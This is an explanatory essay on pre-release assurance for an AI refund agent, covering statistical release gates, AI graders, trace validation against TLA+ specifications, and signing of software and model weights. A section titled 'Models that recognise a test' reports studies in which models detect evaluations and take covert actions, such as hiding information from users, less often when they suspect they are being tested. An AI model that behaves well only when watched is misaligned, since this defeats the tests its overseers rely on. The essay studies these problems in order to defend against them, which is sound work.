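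Real systems have failed on cases similar to ones they handled well. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened for money laundering in a trial at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a software rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Paul and Nandy's second system, which wrote marketing copy, had a safety filter that blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of claims that were true but misleading. A test set containing only openly harmful outputs would have given the filter an excellent score.

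The runs also need to be independent. A team might reach 300 by running 30 conversations ten times each. If the model does the same thing every time it sees a given conversation, the team has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. In practice the bound will lie somewhere between the two. Using many different conversations with few repeats is safer. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which proposes a framework for testing agents with repeated runs, adds that runs can also be dependent because some suppliers store and reuse answers to identical inputs, and because a supplier may update the model partway through a test.

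### Twenty tests in one gate

A gate usually runs many tests, and false alarms add up. Suppose version 2 is no worse than version 1, and 20 independent tests each compare the two with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one test blocks the release is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The gate would stop a sound release about 64% of the time. Engineers who see this will probably learn to rerun or ignore failed tests, which makes the gate useless for catching real failures.

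The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, here 20, so that each has at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. Bhardwaj uses a slightly less strict version called Holm-Bonferroni. Each test produces a p-value, the chance of a result at least as bad as the one observed if version 2 were no worse. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Either method keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or below.

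The correction also makes real faults harder to detect. With the limit at 0.25%, a test needs roughly twice as many runs to keep a 90% chance of detecting the same drop in performance. If the team applies the correction without adding runs, it will get fewer false alarms but miss more faults. The upper bound in the previous sections doesn't need this correction when a release must satisfy every rule, because testing other rules doesn't make a model more likely to pass the test for a rule it breaks.

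### AgentAssay's three verdicts

Bhardwaj's framework has a third verdict for cases with too little evidence. It calculates a range of plausible values for the true pass rate, called a Wilson interval, and compares it with a threshold θ:

- pass, if the lower end of the interval is at or above θ
- fail, if the upper end is below θ
- inconclusive, in every other case

Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The interval starts at about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive in both cases. After 200 runs it starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

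The framework's release gate combines these verdicts with a measure of coverage, which reflects things like how many of the agent's tools the tests used and whether they tried extreme values:

| Decision | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Deploy | Every scenario passes and coverage reaches the minimum |
| Block | Any scenario fails |
| Manual review | No scenario fails, but at least one is inconclusive or coverage is too low |

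With many scenarios, manual review may become the usual outcome. If a sound release has a 90% chance of a clear pass on each of 20 independent scenarios, it will clearly pass all 20 only 12% of the time. Otherwise, the team has to run more trials or have someone other than version 2's author judge the inconclusive results.

To save money, Bhardwaj also uses a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. When the threshold is 90% and the test is meant to detect a drop of ten percentage points, each success lowers a running score by 0.12 and each failure raises it by 0.69. The result is a pass if the score reaches −2.25 and a fail if it reaches +2.89, so 20 straight successes or five straight failures are enough to end the test.

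The experiments covered five models in online shopping, customer support and coding, with 7,605 trials at a total cost of $227. A "fingerprint" summarises each run in 14 numbers describing features such as its length, its cost and which tools the agent called. The main result, according to Bhardwaj, is that comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, whereas pass/fail testing detected none.

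That comparison is weak evidence. Bhardwaj planted no faults and pass rates stayed at 100% throughout, so pass/fail testing had no drop to detect. Without known faults, nobody can tell which fingerprint detections were false alarms. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its results table gives 86% for fingerprints and 94% for the complete system, while the text elsewhere gives 79% and 98%. Bhardwaj says experiments with planted faults are in preparation.

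The reported savings also need to be read with caution. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, saving 78%, but a test in which nothing fails will always stop early. Bhardwaj's own example predicts about 52 runs for an agent that passes 90% of the time. The complete system saved 100% by analysing old recordings, which can't show how a new version behaves, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that a new version needs new runs. The three verdicts and the gate are the parts most worth copying. They use standard statistics and don't depend on these experiments.

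### Fixed pass rates

Many gates use a simpler rule. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of its test scenarios, sends it to a senior human operator between 80% and 95%, and rejects it below 80%. They set no minimum number of scenarios for this rule and attach no confidence interval. Here is how their rule compares with AgentAssay's at a threshold of 95%:

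| Runs passed | Fixed thresholds | 95% interval | AgentAssay's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 of 20 | Approved | 76% to 99% | Inconclusive |
| 950 of 1,000 | Approved | 93% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 980 of 1,000 | Approved | 97% to 99% | Pass |
| 900 of 1,000 | Conditional | 88% to 92% | Fail |

The fixed rule treats 19 passes in 20 runs the same as 950 in 1,000, although an agent that fails almost a quarter of the time could produce the first result. A developer could exploit this by running fewer tests. Under AgentAssay's rule, even an agent that never fails needs 73 runs to meet a 95% threshold.

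Averaging can also hide repeated failures on one important rule, and a confidence interval doesn't fix this. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scenarios test whether the agent falsely promises approval, and it fails all 20. If it passes the other 980, it scores 98% and can still pass under either approval rule if the shop applies that rule to the total score. Each important policy rule needs its own threshold. AgentAssay's gate handles this better because it gives every scenario a verdict and blocks the release if any scenario fails.

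Tuan and Sanyal present the gate as a proposed design and its thresholds as engineering choices. Their pilot study measured how well four methods of writing test scenarios covered the relevant regulations, and did not test the gate itself. The best method covered 48% of 125 requirements, while their certificate would require 95%. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions. On average, the test suites caught between 40% and 57% of these faults, depending on the method, so a high pass rate on such tests is weak evidence that an agent has no faults.

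The shop can check its own tests in the same way. AgentAssay includes deliberate changes for this purpose, such as removing an instruction from the prompt or a tool from the agent. If the team deletes the sentence about approval from version 2's prompt and the behavioural tests still pass, either the sentence is unnecessary or the tests don't check the behaviour it is meant to produce.

### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

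Nothing in statistics makes 95% the right pass rate, and a critic could say that a gate built on such a number only looks rigorous. Paul and Nandy's reply is to make the choice explicit. They calculate the required pass rate as

τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_baseline is the level the developer claimed in its documentation, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and τ_floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. If the shop claimed 97%, tolerated a drop of one point and had a floor of 95%, version 2 would need 96%. The pipeline records all three numbers with their sources, so an auditor can dispute any of them. Setting the numbers still takes judgment, and a developer can lower the required score by claiming less, though never below the floor.

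A developer can also base the threshold on how much harm is acceptable. If the shop has 2,000 conversations about large refunds each month and will accept about two false promises, it needs a violation rate of at most 0.1%, which requires 3,000 clean runs (see the table above). At Bhardwaj's figure of $0.15 per run for a customer-support agent, those runs would cost $450. At his figure of $5 to $15 per run for complex agents, they would cost $15,000 to $45,000, and a developer would have to decide whether the evidence is worth the money. For a harm that the shop couldn't accept even once in a million conversations, it would need about three million runs. Rules against such harms belong in the policy engine wherever the engine can enforce them.

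### Models that recognise a test

The statistics also depend on the model behaving the same way in a test as it does with customers. Needham and colleagues tested part of this, whether models can tell tests from real use, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

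There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to take covert actions such as hiding information from their users. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, the models behaved better the more aware they were. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. These tests tried to provoke deception, and a refund agent has less reason to behave differently when tested. But newer and more capable models may well be better at recognising tests than the ones in these studies.

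This objection is harder to answer than the one about thresholds, because more runs don't help. If a model always recognises the test and behaves well in it, 3,000 clean runs don't show how it treats customers. The shop can make recognition harder by building its tests from real conversations, replacing personal details with realistic ones, and avoiding giveaways such as order number 12345. It can also ask the model to tell its test conversations from real ones, and treat a high score as a reason to distrust the results. A low score is weaker evidence that the results can be trusted, since the model may use cues that it doesn't report. Tests of the written rule don't have this problem, because OPA returns the same answer whether or not the model recognises the test.

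### Tuning to a known test set

Developers can also fit a system to its tests without meaning to. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of the prompt on the same 100 conversations and keeps any version with no violations. If every version has a true violation rate of 3%, each has about a 5% chance of a clean result. Assuming the results are independent, there is about a 62% chance that at least one version passes, even though it is no better than the others.

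The usual remedy is to base the release decision on a second set of conversations that only the gate runs, while engineers use the known set freely during development. This hidden set also becomes less reliable with use, because engineers learn something about its contents from every failure report. The gate can slow this by reporting which rule failed without showing the conversation, limiting the number of attempts, and adding fresh cases from recent customer traffic. Tuan and Sanyal used a related safeguard when an AI model wrote their test scenarios from a structured description of the regulations. They withheld 30% of the regulatory constraints from the model, then measured coverage against a separate checklist drawn from the laws.

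### AI graders

When a rule concerns an action, code can check whether each run broke it, for example by searching the log for a payment without a matching approval. Deciding whether a message falsely promised approval requires interpreting the message, and 3,000 transcripts are a lot for people to read, so teams often use another language model as the grader.

Graders make mistakes in both directions. If *s* is the share of real violations that the grader catches and *f* is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, the rate of violations it reports is

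*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Bhardwaj describes the measured pass rate as the probability that the agent is right multiplied by the probability that the grader is right. This leaves out the bad runs that a grader passes by mistake, which are the ones a release gate most needs to catch. If a grader misses 20% of violations, the team needs 373 clean grades instead of about 300 to support a 1% limit. False alarms cause more trouble in practice. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good runs, a gate that requires 300 clean grades would block a perfect agent 95% of the time. People therefore need to read the flagged runs before the gate counts them.

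Published research on graders doesn't establish how large these errors would be for the shop. Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which AI graders agreed with people more than 80% of the time on the quality of open-ended answers, but also favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they had written themselves. Agreement of 80% is far too low to measure a violation rate of 1%, although deciding whether a message contains a particular false promise is easier than judging overall quality. Tuan and Sanyal also cite AgentAuditor, a 2025 system that judged the safety of agents with human-level accuracy on 2,293 records. In their own study, Claude Sonnet 4 did all the grading with its randomness set to zero, which makes the grades more repeatable but not more accurate. They left the comparison with human graders to future work.

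The shop can test its own grader on transcripts that people have already labelled, including some with planted violations. If the grader catches all 50 planted violations, the formula used for clean runs shows that it could still miss up to 5.8% of violations. That figure holds only if the planted violations resemble the false promises that version 2 would really make.

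## Checking that the running system follows its specification

The shop now has a refund design that passed model checking and a written rule that gives the right answers, but its engineers could still ship a refund tool that departs from both. In the repaired design, an amendment cancels any earlier approval, but the engineer who rewrote the tool may have forgotten to add that step. TLC would still report a pass because it checks the specification and never runs the tool. The tests of the written rule would also pass because they check the policy engine's answers, not whether the tool sends the engine the right amount.

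A running system conforms to its specification if the specification permits every run the system could produce. Nobody can observe all of those runs, so teams usually check a sample by trace validation. They record the events in a run (the trace), map each event to a step in the specification, and check whether the specification permits a sequence of steps that matches the trace.

### Matching a log line by line

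Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, define a match using two sets. *S* contains every finite behaviour, or sequence of states, that the specification allows. *T* contains every behaviour that fits the log, with any value allowed for a variable the log leaves out. The log passes if the two sets overlap:

*S* ∩ *T* ≠ ∅

TLC can search for a behavior that fits both the log and the specification. It reads the log one line at a time and takes only the steps that match the current line. Where the log omits a value, TLC tries the values that the specification allows. The log passes if at least one path reaches the last line.

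Here is the faulty tool's log for the refund that changes after approval, with the tool's "execute" event mapped to the Pay step:

| Log line | Matching step | State in the repaired specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request $150 | Starting state | requested, $150, no approval |
| Approve $150 | Approve | approved, $150, approval for $150 |
| Amend to $900 | Amend | requested, $900, no approval |
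| Execute $900 | None | |

After the third line, an employee may approve or refuse the $900 request, or the customer may amend it again. The Pay step requires either an approval for the full amount or an amount of $100 or less, and this refund meets neither condition. No permitted behaviour matches the whole log, so validation fails at the fourth line.

Model checking produces a counterexample when a check fails, but a failed log validation has no single behaviour to show. TLC can only report the longest match it found, which is three lines in this case. Someone then has to work out whether the fault is in the tool, the specification or the logging. Some mismatches are harmless. If a customer amends a refund to $900 while the tool is already sending an approved $150, the log will show a $150 payment on a $900 request. This fails validation even though nobody received unapproved money. The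 team could permit that sequence in the specification or make the tool refuse amendments once payment has started.

### The same fault without the amounts

If the team removes amounts from the log to protect customers' privacy, the faulty run becomes "request, approve, amend, execute", and TLC can fill in the amounts. It finds a permitted run in which a customer requests $150, an employee approves it, the customer amends it to $50, and the agent pays $50, which needs no approval. The log passes, although the tool paid $900.

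Recording the amount on either the amendment or the payment would catch this fault, but recording only the requested and approved amounts would not. Recording the refund's status would catch it sooner. The faulty tool leaves the refund "approved" after the amendment, but the specification requires "requested", so validation would fail at the third line, before the payment.

Leaving fields out of the log also makes the search larger. Cirstea and colleagues tested a protocol in which a coordinator waits until every participant is ready and then commits a transaction. With 12 participants, TLC explored 74 states when the log was complete and 2.5 million when it contained only event names. Searching depth-first, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another, reduced the 2.5 million to 27,000.

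Sparse logs can still reveal bugs. In one faulty version, the coordinator counted "ready" messages without noting who had sent them, so a participant that repeated its message counted twice and the coordinator could commit too early. Checking a log of event names alone exposed this bug in under a minute. If the logging is correct, a failed match shows that the run broke the specification, even when the log is incomplete. A pass on an incomplete log shows only that the run may have followed the specification.

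### Other ways to compare code with a specification

In the terms used by Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, an implementation refines a specification if every behaviour of the implementation is also a behaviour of the specification:

*B*(implementation) ⊆ *B*(specification)

Trace validation records samples of what the implementation does and checks that the specification permits them. Generating tests from the specification works in the opposite direction, by taking a permitted behaviour, making the implementation follow it, and checking the results. The two methods miss different faults. A refund tool that never pays anyone would pass trace validation, because doing nothing breaks no safety rule, but it would fail the first generated test that expected a payment. A tool that pays every refund requested could complete every permitted sequence of steps, so the generated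 tests would also have to try forbidden sequences to catch it.

A third method is to give two implementations the same inputs and compare their answers, as AWS does with the proven and production versions of Cedar. If the answers differ, at least one implementation has a fault. The method suits Cedar because each decision depends only on the request, the rules and the data supplied with them, so a program can generate test inputs in bulk. The shop could compare its refund rule with a second, simpler version this way. But this wouldn't catch a tool that checks a $150 refund with the engine and then pays $900, because both versions of the rule would give the same correct answer for $150.

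A refinement proof covers every run, including those nobody has tried. Trace validation doesn't, even when engineers have thoroughly verified the specification. But Cirstea and colleagues say that proving each link from a high-level design down to real code is daunting.

### MongoDB's two attempts

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes how the database company MongoDB tried both trace validation and test generation that year. Trace validation failed. Two engineers spent ten weeks trying to check the database server against an existing specification of how its copies agree on which writes are permanent. They checked five handwritten tests and one randomised test, and only one of the handwritten tests passed. Davis later wrote that the traces "never matched our specification", a slight overstatement.

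Logging was the hardest part. The server does many things at once and protects its data with several layers of locks, so the engineers took about a month to find places in the code where they could record a consistent state. The specification was also too simple. It was written as documentation and assumed there was only one leader at a time, while the real server can briefly have two. For each mismatch, the team could fix the code, correct the specification, avoid the tests that triggered it, or alter the log afterwards. They often avoided the tests or altered the log, and worried that altering logs might hide real bugs. A release gate should accept only fixes to the code or the specification, because the other two options let the check pass while the code and specification still disagree.

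The attempt did reproduce one known bug, in which the server counted data as safely stored on a new machine that was still copying it. But validation stopped four steps into the log, leaving 2,683 steps unchecked. The team expected the next specification to take nearly as much work as the first, so they ended the project.

The second attempt involved a mobile product, since discontinued, in which devices and a server had to merge conflicting edits in the same way. Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the merge rules from C++ into TLA+. One combination of edits crashed TLC, which exposed an infinite recursion that was also in the product's code. He then generated 4,913 tests, one for each behaviour of a small case with three participants and a three-element list. These tests covered every branch of the merge code, compared with 21% for the handwritten tests and 92% for millions of runs with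 an automated tool that varies the inputs.

Merging has definite inputs and one right result, so it is much easier to test this way than a group of servers whose timing keeps changing. MongoDB has since applied the method to its storage engine. Its post *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports that 87,143 tests of a small case, with two keys and two transactions, took about 40 minutes to generate and run. The post doesn't mention any bugs that the tests found, so it is better evidence that the method can fit into a release pipeline than that it improves the product.

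### The Confidential Consortium Framework

Microsoft had more success with trace validation. Its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is the software behind Azure Confidential Ledger, a service for keeping tamper-proof records. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team added trace validation to CCF's continuous integration pipeline. Like MongoDB's engineers, the team started with a large C++ program and a specification that didn't quite match it. But they already had a test driver that ran the agreement protocol one step at a time, under a single clock, which made consistent logs much easier to produce.

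The logging took about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the specification took about two engineer-months, including work on TLC itself. A second, simpler specification took about one engineer-week. MongoDB's forecast that every specification would take about as much work as the first therefore doesn't hold in every case, though the CCF team had written the second one with the code in mind.

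The project found six serious bugs before they affected customers. It used several methods, including trace validation and simulation, in which TLC explores random paths through the specification for a set time.

| Bug | How the team found it |
| --- | --- |
| A leader could win an election without a majority in every active group of machines | Model checking for 48 hours on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could treat old entries as permanent too early | Comparing the code with the specification. Simulation later showed that the first fix was unsafe |
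| A rejection message could make a leader treat more entries as permanent | Trace validation, then simulation |
| A machine could delete permanent entries | Investigating logs that failed trace validation |
| A machine could acknowledge entries that might not match the leader's | Trace validation during work on the previous bug |
| A retiring machine could stop too early and leave the network stuck | Simulation, after the team made the specification and tests more realistic |

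The third bug shows why the shop needs to rerun the TLC model checker whenever it edits its specification to make a log pass. In the specification, a rejection left one of the leader's counters unchanged, but in the code the counter could go down. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code. Simulation then found a 34-state sequence that broke one of the main safety properties, and a new test confirmed that the real code had the bug. If the team had stopped once the logs matched, a faulty system would have passed the gate, along with a specification that permitted the fault.

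### The Internet Computer and TraceLink

*Yet more code conformance checking* (Maric, 2025) gives a good reason to repeat the check after every code change. Maric used TLA+ on the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, and found a bug in a Bitcoin-backed token that could have cost millions of dollars. A couple of weeks after the team fixed the bug and verified the model, someone accidentally introduced a variation of the bug while adding a feature. The specification hadn't changed, so it didn't reveal the new bug. A manual security review caught it at the last minute.

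Maric then built a tool that records the state before and after each step during tests and checks whether the specification permits that step. Checking steps individually lets a test start from any state and ignore events outside the program, but it misses changes made between recorded steps. If another program overwrote a refund's approved amount with $900, the next recorded step could be a $900 payment that the specification permits. In his post, Maric describes the approach as best-effort and doesn't report any bugs that the new checks have caught.

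Code generated directly from a specification still needs checking. Hackett and Beschastnikh (2025), in *TraceLinking Implementations with Their Verified Designs*, tested systems built this way with a compiler called PGo. Their tool, TraceLink, adds the logging and maps the events automatically. It found nine previously undetected bugs. Only one was an error in the compiler's translation. Most of the others involved the system's surroundings, such as wrong assumptions about the network or incorrect timeouts, and two were in the logging code. The need for checking presumably extends to code that an AI model writes from a specification.

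Hackett and Beschastnikh also list faults that traces can't reveal. Two bugs may cancel each other out in the log. A system can take only steps the specification allows and still be useless, for example if a badly chosen timeout makes it spend all its time on recovery. Similarly, the refund specification would accept an agent that sends every $5 refund to an employee.

### What the log has to contain

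Each line of the refund log needs the refund's identifier, the event, the amount and the resulting status. It should also identify the exact release bundle, so that nobody can submit version 1's logs as evidence for version 2.

The source of each logged value also matters. The amount paid should come from the payment company's confirmation. Suppose a customer raises a $150 refund to $900 through a web form that doesn't write to the log. If the tool copies the amount paid from the approval record, the log will show $150 requested, approved and paid, even though $900 left the shop's account. Approval lines should come from the system that employees use to approve refunds. If the agent could write them, a hallucinated approval could produce a valid log.

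The log also has to list events in the right order. If it omits the approved amount and puts the amendment before the approval, the faulty run looks like a legal approval of $900. MongoDB's engineers found that their code had to record each event after it happened but before any other machine could react to it. They ran every process on one computer and made each wait for the next millisecond before logging. The shop can more easily order its events by sequence numbers from its refund database.

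Finally, the gate must detect lines missing from the log. It can compare the log with the payment company's own record of the test and block the release if a payment appears in only one of them.

### Tool calls, approvals and free text

These methods come from databases and similar systems, but they also work well for an agent's tool calls and approvals, which are separate events with exact values. The language model's randomness doesn't interfere with checking a log against the specification, because the log records what the agent has already done.

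Conformance checks can't verify most free text. If the model tells a customer "your $900 refund is approved", the log records only a message, and the specification permits messages at any time, so the check passes. The team could use a classifier to turn such messages into "promise" events and require an approval before each one. The result would then depend on the classifier, which, like AI graders, misses some promises and flags some messages that contain none.

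*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a log format for agents, called Message-Action Traces. Each record contains the step number, the agent and its role, a filtered summary of the system's state, the action, the result, and links to the evidence behind any claims. It also lists the rules checked at that step, called contracts, and their verdicts. A step contract applies to one record, for example "this agent may call this tool with these values." A trace contract applies to a sequence, for example "the number of unfinished tasks must decrease within a set number of steps unless the run ends." When a contract fails, the log shows the first step that broke it.

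The contracts are easier to write than a full specification, but anything they don't forbid will pass. One suggested template requires a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. If the shop counted an employee's approval as the verification, the faulty refund would satisfy this contract, because an approval came two steps before the payment. To catch the error, the contract would also have to compare the approved and paid amounts and check that no amendment came between the approval and the payment.

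The framework also stores what engineers need to replay a failed run in continuous integration, including the random seed, saved tool results and any faults they introduced deliberately. A replay with saved results can test a new prompt, but it can't test version 2's refund tool, because the saved results take the tool's place. To protect private data, the log may store redacted values or fingerprints. If amounts appeared only as fingerprints, the checker could detect that the approved and paid amounts differed, but it couldn't directly check whether the payment was above $100. Paduraru and colleagues present definitions and proposed measurements but no experimental results, so nobody yet knows how many faults the framework would catch or how much it would cost to run.

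### Staging and production

A release gate can use traces only if they are collected before the release. The shop can collect them in staging, a copy of the system that uses test payments. The CCF and Internet Computer teams both leave their tracing code out of production builds, so the program they check isn't quite the one they ship. This makes sense for a fast database or blockchain, but a refund agent handles far fewer events, so the shop can keep logging on everywhere and test the same build it releases. Signatures can then show whether the files running are the ones that were approved.

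Production traces arrive after the gate's decision. They may reveal faults that staging missed, such as those caused by unusual customers, slow payments or a change to the rented model. The shop can use them to halt a canary, roll back version 2 or block version 3. To stop the first unapproved payment, the shop would need a monitor that checks each step before it happens, as TraceFix does for messages and shared resources. The monitor is part of the release bundle, and the gate can test it by attempting forbidden payments in staging.

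Before releasing version 2, the team can also use version 1's production logs. It can repeat the recorded sequences of requests, approvals and amendments in staging with the new tool, and check the logs against the specification. Any mismatch means that either the specification is wrong or version 1 has a fault that version 2 may have inherited.

### Runs that nobody has observed

One objection is that observed runs are a tiny part of what a system can do. In the CCF project, model checking explored about 100 million states, while the end-to-end tests reached about 10,000. Davis accepts that complete coverage is usually impossible. Tests of an AI agent may miss the important cases entirely. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 contains an amendment after approval, 300 realistic test conversations have about a 74% chance of including none.

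The shop doesn't have to wait for these cases to occur, because the refund tool is ordinary software that a script can call without the language model. The repaired specification has 13 reachable states for one refund, and in each the script can attempt five actions: approve, refuse, pay, or amend to either of the other two amounts. The specification permits 22 of these 65 combinations, and the tool must reject the other 43. The script can try them all and check the refund's status after each attempt against the specification. This would catch the faulty tool as soon as an amendment failed to cancel an approval. The gate can also require the staging logs to include every permitted step at least once.

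Even then, all 65 attempts could succeed and the tool could still fail on an amount the script didn't try or when two requests arrive together. Cirstea and colleagues varied message delays and failures at random to test more cases, and the shop could similarly introduce slow payments and repeated requests at random. This still wouldn't cover every possible run, so a pass wouldn't prove that the tool always follows its specification.

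A failure is much more informative, even if the team has observed only a few runs. The CCF team's tests had already triggered the bug that could delete permanent entries, but they passed because their assertions were too weak. The team found the bug only when the same runs failed trace validation.

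## Signed artifacts and what a signature must cover

The model check, the policy tests and the staging logs apply only to one version of the refund agent. If an engineer edits the refund tool after the tests finish, or someone replaces a file on its way to the production server, the shop will be running software that those results don't cover. Signatures tie each result to exact bytes and let the production server check that it received the same bytes.

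### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file's bytes. SHA-256, the most common way to compute one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single character of version 2's prompt gives an unrelated result. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) says a digest function must make it difficult to find two inputs with the same digest, and difficult to find an input that matches a given digest. An attacker therefore can't feasibly write a malicious refund tool with the same digest as the approved one.

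A digest published beside a file will reveal a corrupted download, but an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the digest too. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. If H is the digest function, the signer of a file *m* computes

σ = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

and anyone with the public key can compute

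Verify(public key, H(*m*), σ) ∈ {valid, invalid}

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the bytes are safe or that the signer checked them in any way. The shop could sign a tool that pays every refund customers ask for, and the signature would still be valid.

Old signatures also stay valid, so if the shop finds a serious fault in version 1 and replaces it, a script could still reinstall version 1 by mistake. The production server therefore needs a current list of permitted digests as well as the public key.

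### Attestations and provenance

An attestation is a signed statement that a named check gave a named result for a named artifact. The usual format comes from in-toto, an open-source project for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Here is what version 1 of its statement format could contain for the shop's model check:

| Part of the statement | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | The refund specification and its digest |
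| Type of claim | Model-checking result |
| Claim | No violation with up to five refunds, 371,293 states searched |

The digest in the subject matters most. If the statement named only "refund agent, version 2", someone could attach it to any file with that name. Gan and Ghodsi describe an envelope that wraps the statement and holds the signature, and an outer bundle that adds the certificate or public key a verifier needs.

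An attestation is only a claim by whoever signed it. If an engineer can type "no violation" and sign the result, the statement is no more reliable than the engineer's word. The system that ran TLC should write and sign the statement itself, using a key that engineers can't access. In-toto also has a format called a layout, which *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes as a list of the steps in a supply chain, the people who may perform them, and rules for the files that enter and leave each step. With a layout, a verifier can detect a missing step or a packaged file that isn't the one that came out of testing.

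Provenance is a verifiable record of how, where and from what an artifact was built. The main guidelines for it are Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), and SLSA (2025) released the current version, 1.2, in November. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build L1 | The build platform records how it built the package | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit, but is trivial to forge |
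| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Detects tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build steps | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

SLSA version 1.2 added a *Source* track, whose first level requires ordinary version control. The second level requires a lasting history with signed records of each change, the third requires the repository to enforce the organisation's rules, and the fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change, including edits made during review. An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot" from that review, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that acts on any engineer's instructions would be a poor candidate for the exemption.

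SLSA states that these levels don't show whether developers wrote secure code and offer little protection against a producer who ships malicious software on purpose. An artifact's level is also independent of the levels of its dependencies. If the shop built its refund agent at L3 around weights from an unknown publisher, the agent's code would still be at L3, but that level wouldn't apply to the weights.

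### One artifact from build to production

Version 2's refund tool would pass through these steps:

1. An engineer commits the new code, a colleague reviews the final revision, and the repository signs a record of both.
2. The build platform fetches that commit, packages the tool with the libraries it needs, and computes the package's digest.
3. The platform signs provenance linking the digest to the commit, the repository and the build instructions.
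4. The staging systems fetch the package by its digest, run the policy and conformance tests, and sign an attestation for each result.
5. The release system adds the digest to a signed list covering the whole bundle.
6. The production server downloads the package, recomputes its digest, and verifies the signatures. It then checks that the expected systems signed, and that the provenance names the shop's own repository and build platform.

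If anything in step 6 fails or is missing, the server does not start the tool. Each system must refer to the package by digest, because a label such as "latest" can point to one package during the tests and a different one an hour later.

Requiring provenance from the build platform would stop an engineer who builds the tool on a laptop and uploads it directly, because that package would have none. SLSA gives the attack on Codecov, a company whose software measures test coverage, as an example. The attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file where customers would download it, and checking provenance would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build. The SolarWinds attack was harder to stop because the attackers had compromised the build platform, which could then have signed false provenance. SLSA's third build level is mainly meant for that case.

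None of this would reveal that the tool lacks the line that should cancel an approval after an amendment. If the engineer forgot the line and the reviewer didn't notice, every signature on the faulty tool would still be valid.

### Signing very large weight files

A language model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes across dozens of files, so publishers sign a list instead of each file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a separate signature file that contains a manifest, which lists every file with its digest, and one signature over the whole manifest:

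*M* = [(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))], σ = Sign(private key, H(*M*))

The manifest is only a few kilobytes, even for an enormous model. Changing one byte of a weight file changes its digest, which then no longer matches the manifest, and editing the manifest to match invalidates the signature. A verifier also has to reject files that the manifest doesn't list. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions tell users to make sure nobody has added, removed or modified files, but they exclude two version-control items from the check. Excluding files is harmless only if the serving software never reads them.

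The verifier must still read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an old model with about 1.6 billion parameters. At that speed, a 131-gigabyte model would take about nine minutes, if each GPT2-XL parameter takes four bytes. That delay may tempt a team to verify the files once, at download, and trust the copy on disk for months.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets many processors hash one file at once. The software splits the file into blocks, hashes each block separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains. If the publisher changes one of 1,024 blocks, it needs only 11 new hashes, one for the block and ten for the levels above it. Gan and Ghodsi compute the tree on the graphics processors that will run the model, while the weights load, and report speeds up to 269 times those of their CPU baseline. Checking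 the weights as they load also catches changes made on disk after the download.

Some large publishers have begun signing their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* announced that the company had signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, including a 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it posts on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These are the publishers' own announcements, and they don't show how many customers verify the signatures.

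Even basic information about a model's origins is scarce. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% named the model they derived from, and 7.1% declared any training data. These entries are also unsigned, and whoever uploads a model can write anything in them.

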